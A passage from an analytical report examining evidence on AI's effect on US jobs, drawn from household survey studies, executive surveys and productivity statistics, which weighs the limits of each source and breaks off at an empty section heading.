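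The February 2026 update reached the same conclusion. According to Rogelberg, the occupational mix was still changing, but not fast enough to signal a massive shift, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. Gimbel said a recession would be AI's next big test in the labor market, because it could push companies to adopt the technology on a large scale.

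Exposed and unexposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, which weakens simple comparisons like these. A follow-up to the Yale study, cited in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2026) review of economic indicators, adjusts for such differences and also finds no evidence of a link between exposure and employment.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Two months before the Yale study, the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, published *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), which also looked for effects of AI in these data. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed.

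The two economists then checked whether displaced workers were leaving the labor force or changing occupations instead of becoming unemployed. The most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labor force a year later, and the share who left had been roughly flat since 2022. They were no more likely to change occupation than before, and moves into less exposed work were well below their 2018 level. Employment had also grown steadily in the industries that employ the most exposed workers. Within the information sector, growth had stalled in publishing and in data processing, where more than a third of businesses used AI, but both had expanded rapidly after the pandemic, and the stall could have been a correction.

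The 0.30 and 0.94 figures do not rule out an effect of AI on unemployment. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid and already have lower unemployment, while the least exposed group includes construction helpers and others whose jobs are more sensitive to the economy. In an ordinary slowdown, unemployment would probably rise more among the least exposed workers. AI could therefore have raised unemployment somewhat in the most exposed group while the least exposed group still had the larger increase. Eckhardt and Goldschlag acknowledge that their comparison cannot establish cause and effect because of such differences between workers.

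They also repeated the analysis with other ways of scoring exposure, five in all, and the results were broadly similar. With two of the five, however, unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen by about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else. Researchers had produced both of those scores by asking language models which tasks AI could do. The differences are small, but the choice of score matters because 0.3 points is about as large as the whole increase the main analysis found among exposed workers.

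In July 2026 the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) updated the main comparison, using the same exposure scores and the original code. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. SIEPR takes this as a sign that the job market has softened broadly, with little evidence of significant job losses from AI.

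That fairly describes the totals since 2022, but the change between the two versions has received too little attention. In early 2025, unemployment had risen 0.64 percentage points less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. By 2026, the difference had shrunk to 0.08 points. If the two calculations use comparable starting points, unemployment rose by almost half a point in about a year among the most exposed workers and barely moved among the least exposed.

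An AI effect that began in 2025 would produce roughly this pattern, but so would the downsizing of the federal government, which employs many people in exposed office occupations. Winter layoffs in construction may also have inflated the early-2025 figure for the least exposed group. Nobody has separated these explanations. The comparison still shows no excess unemployment among exposed workers since 2022, but it is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it was in 2025.

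Overall unemployment did not rise over the following months. BLS (2026) reported a rate of 4.1% in August, little changed from a year earlier.

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, published a study that tried to reflect more closely how people use AI. Their measure, "observed exposure," starts with the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and counts those that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude, the company's chatbot. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely count in full, and tasks it helps them with count half. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

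The economists compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with an exposure score of zero, before and after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment rose slightly among the exposed workers relative to the other group, but the change was not statistically significant. There was a hint of an effect on hiring, as the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in highly exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022. That drop was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 had none. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts on March 8 because it had reversed the labels for the two groups.

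Anthropic sells the software whose effects it was studying, and a finding of no extra unemployment is convenient for a company facing public anger over jobs. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI may eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, so the finding does not simply repeat the company's message. The unemployment figures come from public data that anyone can reanalyze. The usage data are harder for outsiders to check, and they cover only one company's customers and lean heavily toward programming.

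Two later analyses are less reassuring. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), an August brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used the CPS to examine how quickly unemployed people find work. Job-finding rates for workers more and less exposed to AI had historically moved closely together, but they diverged after 2023, falling most for people from highly exposed occupations. The decline was also concentrated among workers with stable employment histories. Their job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, compared with 2 points for a group that is unemployed more often. In the Great Recession, the two groups' rates fell by 19 and 10 points, so the recent pattern does not look like an ordinary downturn.

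This is hard to reconcile with the Yale finding that people from exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer, since a lower chance of finding work should eventually lengthen unemployment. The two teams used different exposure scores and different measures of how long people search, which may explain some of the disagreement. The Richmond brief ranks occupations by how far their tasks overlap with AI patents, using a 2019 method that predates ChatGPT. Its high-exposure group includes engineers as well as programmers and financial analysts, so its results may reflect problems in technical work that have little to do with language models. The brief also does not show how much of the decline is specific to AI-exposed occupations and how much is common to all workers.

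The other analysis, *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, covers workers aged 55 and over. After accounting for each occupation's earlier trend, it finds that older workers in exposed jobs have become somewhat more likely to leave work or become unemployed since ChatGPT's release. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, by contrast, had found no rush to retire.

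### The slowdown in programming jobs

If AI is reducing employment anywhere, programming is a likely place to find it, because writing code is among the most common uses of AI. Crane and Soto (2026) looked for an effect there in *AI and Coder Employment*, a March working paper. Both economists work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper represents their own views. They used a government database of job skills to define a group of "coders" that includes software developers, programmers and database administrators, and makes up about 3.7% of US employment. A group this large is much easier to follow in the CPS than any one occupation.

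Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterward. Part of that slowdown could reflect slower growth in the industries that employ coders, since many technology companies stopped growing in 2022. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coder employment had kept pace with other employment in each industry. For example, if an industry employs 100 coders and the rest of its workforce grows by 10%, the expected number of coders is 110. If there are only 103, Crane and Soto attribute the missing seven to something that affected coders in particular.

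With this adjustment, coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. Over three years that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. As a check, Crane and Soto tested the least exposed occupations and found no consistent slowdown.

Coder employment kept growing, so the 500,000 figure does not represent a fall in the number of coders. Most of the people who would otherwise have become coders probably took other jobs, in which case total employment would have changed by much less. Crane and Soto say they do not interpret the result to mean that AI eliminated half a million jobs.

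The estimate is also less certain than the headline figure implies. When the authors made the coder group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the results still showed slower growth, but about half were no longer statistically significant. A formal test dated the break in the trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The authors suspect that this date reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. The gap between actual and predicted employment did not widen significantly until mid-2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

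A change in tax law in 2022 also raised the cost of employing developers, because companies had to spread their deductions for software development over several years. The slowdown also appears in industries with relatively few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. But the method cannot rule out over-hiring as a cause. If companies hired too many programmers in 2021, but not too many accountants or salespeople, the correction would look the same as a shock specific to coders.

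Even with these problems, this is probably the best evidence in the household data of a national effect on a large occupation. A slowdown of this kind would mostly not appear in layoff announcements. Employers may also have cut back on hiring before AI saved them any work because, as Crane and Soto note, a company that expects AI to replace some labor soon has reason to stop hiring now.

### Effects the survey could miss

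All of these studies except the occupational-mix test depend on identifying the right occupations, and exposure scores are an unreliable way to do that. The Yale co-authors found little correlation between an occupation's exposure and how much its workers used Claude, but Anthropic's economists found that 97% of the tasks people brought to Claude counted as feasible under the exposure scores. Both findings can be true because people use AI mostly for exposed tasks but don't use it for many other exposed tasks. Authorizing drug refills, for example, gets the highest possible exposure score, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it.

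Measures of actual use can depend heavily on how researchers treat tasks with no recorded use. The Yale team used Anthropic's data to estimate the share of workers in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks. The estimate was about 70% when the team left out tasks with no recorded use, and in the low single digits when it counted them as zero.

Crane and Soto compared a widely used exposure score with a measure of Claude use, using each to separate a top group of occupations, with about a fifth of employment, from the rest. The two measures agreed on only about half of the top group. Misclassifying occupations tends to hide effects. If AI has raised the unemployment rate by 1 percentage point in the occupations it affects, but only half of the workers in the "highly exposed" group are in those occupations, the increase for the whole group will be about half a point. The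 comparison group may also contain some affected workers, which would narrow the difference further.

Occupation codes also miss changes within jobs. If software takes over half of a paralegal's work and the paralegal spends the time on something else, the survey still records a paralegal. AI can also eliminate jobs in occupations that are less exposed to it. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm with one high-skilled and two low-skilled workers, where AI can do a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks. The firm might give that worker some of the low-skilled workers' duties and lay off one of them. The lost job would be in the less exposed occupation, so comparing occupations by exposure would make the more exposed workers look better off.

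An effect that has only just started is also hard to tell from no effect. The Yale paper notes that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces, because companies had to invest and reorganize around them. It presents the similar pace of change since ChatGPT as reassuring, and for the near term it is, but both technologies went on to change office work a great deal. An economy that looks much as it did 33 months into the computer era could be heading for the same slow transformation, or a faster one.

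How large an effect would have to be before the survey could detect it depends on the comparison:

| Measure | Smallest change likely to stand out | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| National unemployment rate, one month to the next | 0.3 percentage points | 500,000 |
| Total employment in the household survey, one month to the next | 650,000 people | 650,000 |
| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure, since ChatGPT | 1 percentage point | 400,000 |

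The numbers of people in the first and last rows assume a labor force of about 171 million, calculated from the August 2026 unemployment figures. The 1-point threshold is Anthropic's own rough estimate. Its economists use it to argue that their method would detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment in the most exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, and it surely would. But the method would probably have missed it if AI had put 200,000 people from that group out of work, and employers attributed only about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025.

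The dissimilarity index is no more sensitive, since moving 500,000 jobs from coding to other occupations, the whole shortfall that Crane and Soto estimated, would raise it by only about 0.3 points. The same survey can therefore show a noticeable slowdown for programmers and no unusual change in the occupational mix.

The Yale co-authors acknowledge this limit, writing that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a house burning down. They are right about large effects, since AI could hardly have put several million people out of work by early 2026 without leaving some trace in these data. But the comparison understates how many people a missed effect could involve. In a labor force of 171 million, an effect too small for these tests to detect could still involve a few hundred thousand people.

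## What executives reported when surveyed

Unlike researchers who rely on household data, those who survey executives can ask directly how AI has changed a company's headcount. The accuracy of the answers depends on how much the executives know and how candid they are, but executives have less reason to think about the share price when answering a central bank's questionnaire than when speaking publicly.

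### How the four-country survey worked

For *Firm Data on AI*, the survey that featured in the February dispute, Yotzov and colleagues used four existing business panels. Nearly 6,000 executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed collected about 1,000 responses in the United States, the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) about 2,500, Australia's Macquarie University 602, and the Bank of England the rest.

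In the US and Britain, staff telephone prospective members to confirm their job and employer, and members are unpaid. This matters because people often pose as executives in surveys that pay. The paper cites a study that found impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents. About 70% of the US respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

The executives first selected the kinds of AI their firm used from a list that included robots, self-driving vehicles and older machine learning as well as text generation, so the results cover more than generative AI. They then reported how AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years" and what effect they expected over the next three. The five possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a small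 change as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and no impact as zero. The questions about productivity, meaning sales volume per employee, had the same format.

In every country except Australia, the researchers weighted each answer by the firm's employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counted a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. In the US, the executives who reported no effect on employment ran firms with about 89% of the workers in the survey. The usual summary, that nine in ten executives saw no effect, is therefore slightly inaccurate, but the share of workers is more useful than a count of executives for judging total employment.

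### The past three years

Across the four countries, more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on productivity. In the US, the figures were 89% for employment and 91% for productivity. Some of the remaining firms reported gains and others losses, and the average effect on employment was close to zero.

| Average effect of AI | Executives, four countries | Executives, US | Employees, US |
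|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, past three years | 0.00% | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Productivity, past three years | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Employment, next three years | −0.68% | −1.19% | +0.45% |
| Productivity, next three years | +1.44% | +2.25% | +0.92% |

The abstract of the February version said "over 80%" of firms reported no impact, and SIEPR was still citing 80% in July. But the body of that version already contained the 90% and 89% figures, and the March revision changed the abstract to "nine-in-ten" without changing these results. "Over 80%" may have referred to firms that reported no effect on either measure. The paper doesn't report that share, but it must lie between about 79% and 89%. Australia is the only country where the figures for the individual measures are close to 80%.

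### The next three years

The same executives expected AI to have much larger effects in the future. About 26% thought it would reduce employment at their firms over the next three years, including 8% who expected a reduction of more than 5%, while 63% expected no effect. On average, they predicted that AI would reduce employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%.

The four-country average of 0.7% understates the reduction that US executives expected, which was 1.2%. The average weights each country by its number of responses, and only about a sixth came from the United States. German executives, who expected almost no change, supplied more than twice as many.

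Converting the US forecast into jobs requires a figure for private employment. In a follow-up published in May, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, multiplied expected AI spending of $2,068 per employee by total private payrolls and got about $280 billion. That implies roughly 135 million workers, so the forecast reduction is

$$135 \text{ million} \times 0.0119 \approx 1.6 \text{ million jobs}$$

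over three years, or about 45,000 a month.

The calculation assumes that the surveyed firms represent all private employers and that AI does not change government employment. The 1.6 million is the difference between employment with AI and employment without it, so if other causes added 2 million jobs over the same period, total employment would still rise by 400,000.

The researchers assumed a 7.5% cut for every firm that expected a large reduction. A company planning to shed two-fifths of its staff, as Block did in February, would therefore count the same as one planning to shed 6%. If the firms in that group meant 15% on average, the four-country forecast would be a reduction of about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

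A loss of 45,000 jobs a month would be too small for the government's employer survey to detect, as would the smaller loss that Goldman Sachs forecast. Over a year, though, losing 45,000 jobs a month would add up to nearly three times the total job growth of 2025. The paper's total of 1.75 million fewer jobs across all four countries looks too low. It applies the 0.7% average to about 250 million workers, but the US forecast alone accounts for most of the 1.75 million, and British executives expected an even larger percentage reduction.

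The past effect that executives reported, −0.09% over three years, amounts to about 120,000 US jobs, more than the 71,825 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted from 2023 through 2025. The estimate is fragile because only about one in ten respondents reported any effect, and it includes jobs that companies never filled. Still, the survey, which people cited against the layoff announcements, is compatible with all of those announcements being true.

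Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the winter they expected 1.4%. Among those who expected reductions and said how they would make them, about two-thirds of the total was to come from hiring fewer people. If American firms did the same, roughly a million of the 1.6 million jobs would be lost without layoffs, so Challenger's layoff count would not include them.

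In December 2025 the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 employees in the US, who instead predicted on average that AI would raise employment at their firms by about 0.5%. The paper's abstract compares this with the 0.7% reduction that executives in four countries expected, but a comparison with US executives alone is fairer and gives a gap of about 1.6 percentage points.

Executives' answers probably deserve more weight than employees' on this question because executives set hiring budgets that most employees never see. The employee survey also covered only people who had worked the previous week, so it excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. The case for favoring executives' answers is weaker on productivity, because employees may know better what the software does for their own work. Employees expected less than half the productivity gain that US executives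 did.

### What finance chiefs expected, by firm size and type of job

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 748 US executives similar questions over the same winter. Most were chief financial officers on a panel that Duke University runs with the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. The two surveys are not fully independent, because the Atlanta Fed took part in both and its economist Brent Meyer worked on both papers.

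The finance chiefs reported that AI had essentially no effect on total employment in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026, weighted to match the US economy, amount to a reduction of just under 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs. This is close to a third of the 1.2% reduction that US executives in the other survey expected over three years.

The March version gave a 95% confidence interval of 78,000 to 925,000 jobs. In a May revision, Baslandze and colleagues kept the estimate but narrowed the interval to 262,000 to 741,000. Both intervals exclude zero. The difference comes from how they combined four sectors. The March interval equals the sum of the sectors' extremes, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. The May interval results from treating the sectors' errors as independent, which is more reasonable.

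Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected an increase of about 0.1%. Finance and high-skill services, which include information and professional services, accounted for about three-quarters of the expected losses. Large firms have more people doing the same narrow tasks, which makes it easier to automate a whole job. They also gave labor costs more weight than small firms did as a reason to invest in AI. But labor costs still ranked low, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.9 for making production more efficient.

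The executives also described in their own words which roles AI would replace or enhance. Half wrote that it would replace none, and 44% named some. They mentioned replacement twice as often as enhancement for office and administrative work, but for computer occupations, including software developers, they mentioned replacement about six times for every ten mentions of enhancement. They expected routine clerical jobs to fall by 2.2 percentage points by 2028, from about 19% of the workforce at the average firm, and skilled technical jobs to rise by 1.4 points as a share of the workforce.

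The executives' forecast for clerical jobs fits the fall in the number of secretaries since 2022. Their answers about computer work are harder to reconcile with the slowdown in coding jobs that Crane and Soto found, although a firm can hire fewer programmers when a tool makes each one more productive.

### The gap between perceived and calculated productivity gains

The same survey yields two estimates of how much AI raised productivity. One is the executives' direct answer about output per worker. For the other, the researchers subtracted each firm's reported effect of AI on employment from its reported effect on revenue:

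$$\text{implied productivity growth} = \text{revenue growth from AI} - \text{employment growth from AI}$$

A firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and no change in staff therefore has an implied gain of 1%. For 2025, the direct answers averaged 1.8%, while the implied gain was 0.6%. For 2026, the direct answers averaged 3.0%, and the implied gain was 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, since better or faster work may take time to bring in revenue. They note that the direct answers for 2025 are about equal to the implied gains for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag. This is plausible, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, and the gap is 1.2 points in both years. The same pattern would appear if executives overrate AI. The implied gains also come from the executives' answers rather than from company accounts.

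The two surveys also differ on productivity. US executives in the four-country survey put the gain at 0.24% over three years, while the finance chiefs reported 1.8% in 2025 alone. The executives answered about sales per employee and the finance chiefs about output per worker, a looser measure that can include better or faster work that customers haven't paid for. Estimates of AI's productivity effect evidently depend heavily on the question's wording. The employment estimates agree much better, perhaps because employment is easier to define.

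### Answers from later in 2026

In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed asked executives how AI would affect their firms' "hiring levels" over the next 12 months. They expected a reduction of 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. Executives in professional and business services expected a 1.8% reduction for workers without degrees.

Barrero and colleagues call these effects modest and consistent with the earlier survey, but whether they are depends on how executives understood the question. If executives were thinking of headcount, they expected nearly as large a reduction in one year as US executives had previously expected in three. If they were thinking of hires, 1% is about 600,000 a year at December's pace, which is closer to the finance chiefs' estimate. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show whether expectations had worsened.

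Low spending helps explain why so many firms had noticed no effect. In March, more than half of respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, an amount unlikely to let a firm replace much of its workforce. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee.

In response to further questions in early 2026, about half of the finance chiefs on the panel said they expected AI to cause no job losses at their companies in either 2026 or 2028. The overall effect the panel expected remained small.

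### The Census Bureau's much larger survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers many more firms, including very small ones. It samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. From November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026, it included extra questions about AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, a rate of around 10%.

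Few executives had seen any change in employment. SIEPR puts the share reporting any effect at 5%, with as many firms reporting gains as losses. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* similarly puts the share reporting AI-related decreases at 2%. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all firms or only of firms that use AI. If they cover only AI users, firms reporting an effect would make up less than 1% of all businesses.

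Total employment can change even if as many firms report adding jobs as cutting them. If ten small agencies each add one person and ten large banks each cut a hundred, the survey shows ten gains and ten losses, but employment falls by 990. There is some reason to suspect such an imbalance, because the Census researchers found that firms using AI in more parts of the business, and investing more in it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. They found no such link for firms whose employees only used AI in their own tasks.

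The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from December to May, far below the Atlanta Fed's November figure of 78%. As the Federal Reserve (2026) explained, the Census figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed's weights firms by employment. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees do.

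But weighting explains only part of the gap, because the employment-weighted Census figure is still just 32%. The Atlanta survey gave respondents a list of technologies to tick, which probably reminded some of them of tools they would otherwise have forgotten. Its respondents were also mostly senior managers, whereas Yotzov and colleagues note that the people who fill in the Census form typically are not executives and may not know about all the AI their firm uses. Census respondents could miss effects on employment for the same reason.

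### How well executives can judge the effect

AI's effect on a company's employment is the difference between how many people it employs and how many it would have employed without AI. Executives know the first number, but nobody can observe the second. Suppose a firm buys an AI tool, loses a big customer and leaves six vacancies unfilled. Its finance chief can only guess how many of the six it would have filled without the tool, and "no impact" is the easiest answer.

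Both research teams defend their use of executives' forecasts by showing that past ones were fairly accurate. Yotzov and colleagues describe the match between forecasts and outcomes as tight, which overstates it. In one of their comparisons, with about 40,700 forecasts of employment growth, firms that expected to grow 10 percentage points faster than others grew only 4.7 points faster. More importantly, these past forecasts were of total growth. Researchers can't check a forecast of AI's contribution to growth in the same way, even afterward.

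The answer options were also too coarse to capture small effects. In the finance chiefs' survey, the smallest reduction a firm could report was 1% to 5%, so a company with 100,000 employees that had used AI to eliminate 900 jobs would have had to choose "little to no change." A layoff that size would be prominent if the company announced it. Small increases were rounded away too, so the rounding doesn't necessarily bias the average, but it inflates the share of firms reporting no effect.

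Neither survey can count jobs at firms that don't exist yet. Barrero and colleagues add that executives don't account for the extra demand that higher productivity and incomes would create across the economy. For both reasons, they think their employment estimates are too pessimistic. They may be right, but the surveys also leave out firms that close because of AI, so they would miss the job losses at, for example, a translation agency that closed after losing its customers to a chatbot.

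### Why the largest firms matter most

A typical firm's answer can be very misleading about AI's effect on total employment. An economy might have 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 9,010. If the large firm uses AI to cut 5% of its staff and the others see no effect, 99% of firms will report no effect while total employment falls by 4.5%.

Weighting by employment deals with most of this problem, so the results from *Firm Data on AI* are better evidence about total jobs than the Census count of firms. But weighting cannot make up for large companies missing from the sample. A panel of about 1,000 US firms will include few of the very large companies whose layoffs make the news, and the result could change noticeably if an executive from one of them joined or left the panel.

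Baslandze and colleagues limit that risk by capping the weights at the 95th percentile of firm size. This makes the estimate steadier but gives the largest employers less influence than their share of jobs justifies. Expected job losses rose with firm size in their survey, so the cap probably makes the 502,000 estimate somewhat too low. Similarly, in the British data from the four-country survey, a firm with ten times as many employees as an otherwise similar firm expected a reduction about half a percentage point larger.

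### "No effect" for researchers, "AI efficiencies" for investors

The surveys and the layoff announcements may differ because executives are candid with researchers and exaggerate for investors. They have less reason to exaggerate in a survey, where their answers are averaged with everyone else's. Finance chiefs also ranked labor costs low among their reasons for buying AI, which fits the suspicion that companies overstate AI's part in layoffs.

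But the executives who blamed AI for large layoffs and those who answered the finance chiefs' survey are mostly different people. Few companies blamed AI for large layoffs, and many of them are technology firms or very large employers, whereas the median firm in the survey had 118 employees. Even if those companies were all telling the truth, nearly all of the survey's respondents could truthfully report no effect.

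Executives who reported "no effect" were describing the past three years, while Amazon's Jassy in June 2025, HP and many others were talking about what AI would let them do later. When asked about the future, the surveyed executives also predicted reductions in employment, though much smaller ones. "Efficiency" can also mean more sales from the same staff, which is mainly what they expected. Their US forecasts of higher productivity and lower employment together imply about 1% more output.

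Comparing the same company's survey answers with its public statements would be a more direct test of AI-washing. Neither research team did this, and they might not have found enough cases, because panels of this size include so few companies that announced large layoffs.

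## The argument from productivity figures

The executives in these surveys credited AI with modest productivity gains, but only at their own firms. Oxford Economics had already tried to judge from national productivity figures whether companies in general were replacing workers with AI.

### Oxford Economics' test

Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), a January 7 briefing, argues that companies were unlikely to be replacing workers with AI on a large scale. If they were, they would need fewer workers for the same output, so productivity growth should be accelerating, and in general it wasn't. The consultancy added that this could change quickly if AI kept improving and many firms adopted it.

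*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics found productivity growth had slowed, which the firm attributed to the business cycle. Official US figures available that day also showed a slowdown, with output per hour up 1.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 2.8% in 2024.

The next day, however, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualized productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%. Economists polled by Reuters had expected 3.0%, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. The new figure made the briefing's claim of no acceleration less secure for the United States. It did not refute the claim, since growth over the whole year was still only 1.9% and the briefing also covered other countries.

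Oxford Economics also suspected companies of presenting bad news as good, since citing AI "conveys a more positive message to investors." The productivity argument gives this suspicion little support, because the companies that announced AI layoffs could have been exceptions.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a broader version of the argument on February 14. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1980s remark about computers. Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the "Magnificent 7" technology firms. The evidence on margins adds to the argument because replacing staff with cheaper software should raise profits unless competition forces a company to pass the savings on to customers.

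### How small an effect the figures can reveal

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and software then takes over one worker's job. The remaining 99 produce the same 100 units, so output per worker rises by about 1.01%:

$$\frac{100/99}{100/100} = \frac{1}{0.99} \approx 1.0101$$

For small changes, the percentage gain in productivity is almost equal to the percentage of workers replaced. The roughly 55,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 were about 0.035% of payroll jobs, so they could have raised productivity by only about that much. The 502,000 jobs that finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate in 2026 would raise productivity by about 0.3%.

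Quarterly figures are far too noisy to reveal either effect. The bureau calculates productivity by dividing an estimate of output by an estimate of hours worked. It then expresses the quarterly change as an annual rate, which roughly quadruples any error. If it overestimates output by 0.25% in one quarter, it will overstate annualized growth by about one percentage point.

It also revises the estimates heavily as better data arrive:

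| Quarter | Earlier estimate of annualized growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

These figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP. Most of the later estimates come from the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the last comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The average revision in the table is 0.7 percentage points, more than twice what the loss of 502,000 jobs over a year would add to productivity growth.

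The first estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over a full year is steadier, and productivity rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But even annual growth varies considerably for reasons unrelated to AI, so an effect of 0.3 percentage points would be hard to detect.

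The test is much better at ruling out very large effects. If AI had replaced 3% of private-sector workers over the past year, or about 4 million people, while output held up, that would have added about 3 points to productivity growth. Actual growth was 2.1%, so output per hour would have had to fall without AI, which is hard to believe.

### Brynjolfsson's case for a take-off

The day after Slok's note, Ma's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) described a Financial Times article in which Brynjolfsson used the revised job figures to argue the opposite. Forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7% even though employers had added few jobs. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes the passage in which Brynjolfsson called this combination of high output and much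 lower labor input "the hallmark of productivity growth." He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade.

The reasoning about job growth is sound, but the downward revision of 403,000 was about 0.25% of payroll jobs, so it adds only about a quarter of a point to productivity growth. Most of the 2.7% must come from elsewhere, including the strong growth in output.

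That part of the estimate has held up less well. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported fourth-quarter growth in business output of 2.6%, but by August the bureau had lowered that figure to 1.3%. Business output makes up most of GDP.

Whether 2025 was a good year for productivity also depends on the measure. In March the bureau reported that productivity in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.8% higher than a year earlier, close to Brynjolfsson's estimate, but that average productivity for 2025 was only 2.2% higher than for 2024. Later that month it lowered these figures to 2.5% and 2.1%, as Used Car News reported in *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Average annual productivity grew faster in 2024, by 3.0%, which makes it difficult to see 2025 as the year productivity took off.

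Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. As The Decoder pointed out, he also has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded an AI consulting firm. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by geekway, describes his public bet that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. He is ahead so far, because growth averaged 2.1% from late 2019 to mid-2026, but he can win whether or not AI is the cause.

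Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, had somewhat more specific evidence. Ma reports that Brown found output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts were probably a correction of pandemic over-hiring, but because the cuts had continued while the industry boomed, he thought AI was now contributing heavily to them. His evidence at least comes from the industry where AI use is heaviest, though companies that had greatly over-hired could still have been correcting for it in 2025.

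### Furman's smaller estimate

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, also sees stronger productivity growth but attributes much less of it to AI. In July 2026 he told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, and slightly faster recently. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* that Furman thought AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total over that period. Since productivity rose by roughly 14% overall, AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the increase.

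If companies had used all of this small contribution to employ fewer people, they would have needed nearly 700,000 fewer private-sector workers for the same output. Furman does not claim that this happened. He said that disruption had appeared among young workers and in particular industries but had not spread widely. His estimate is compatible with Oxford Economics' conclusion.

### Other reasons productivity could have grown faster

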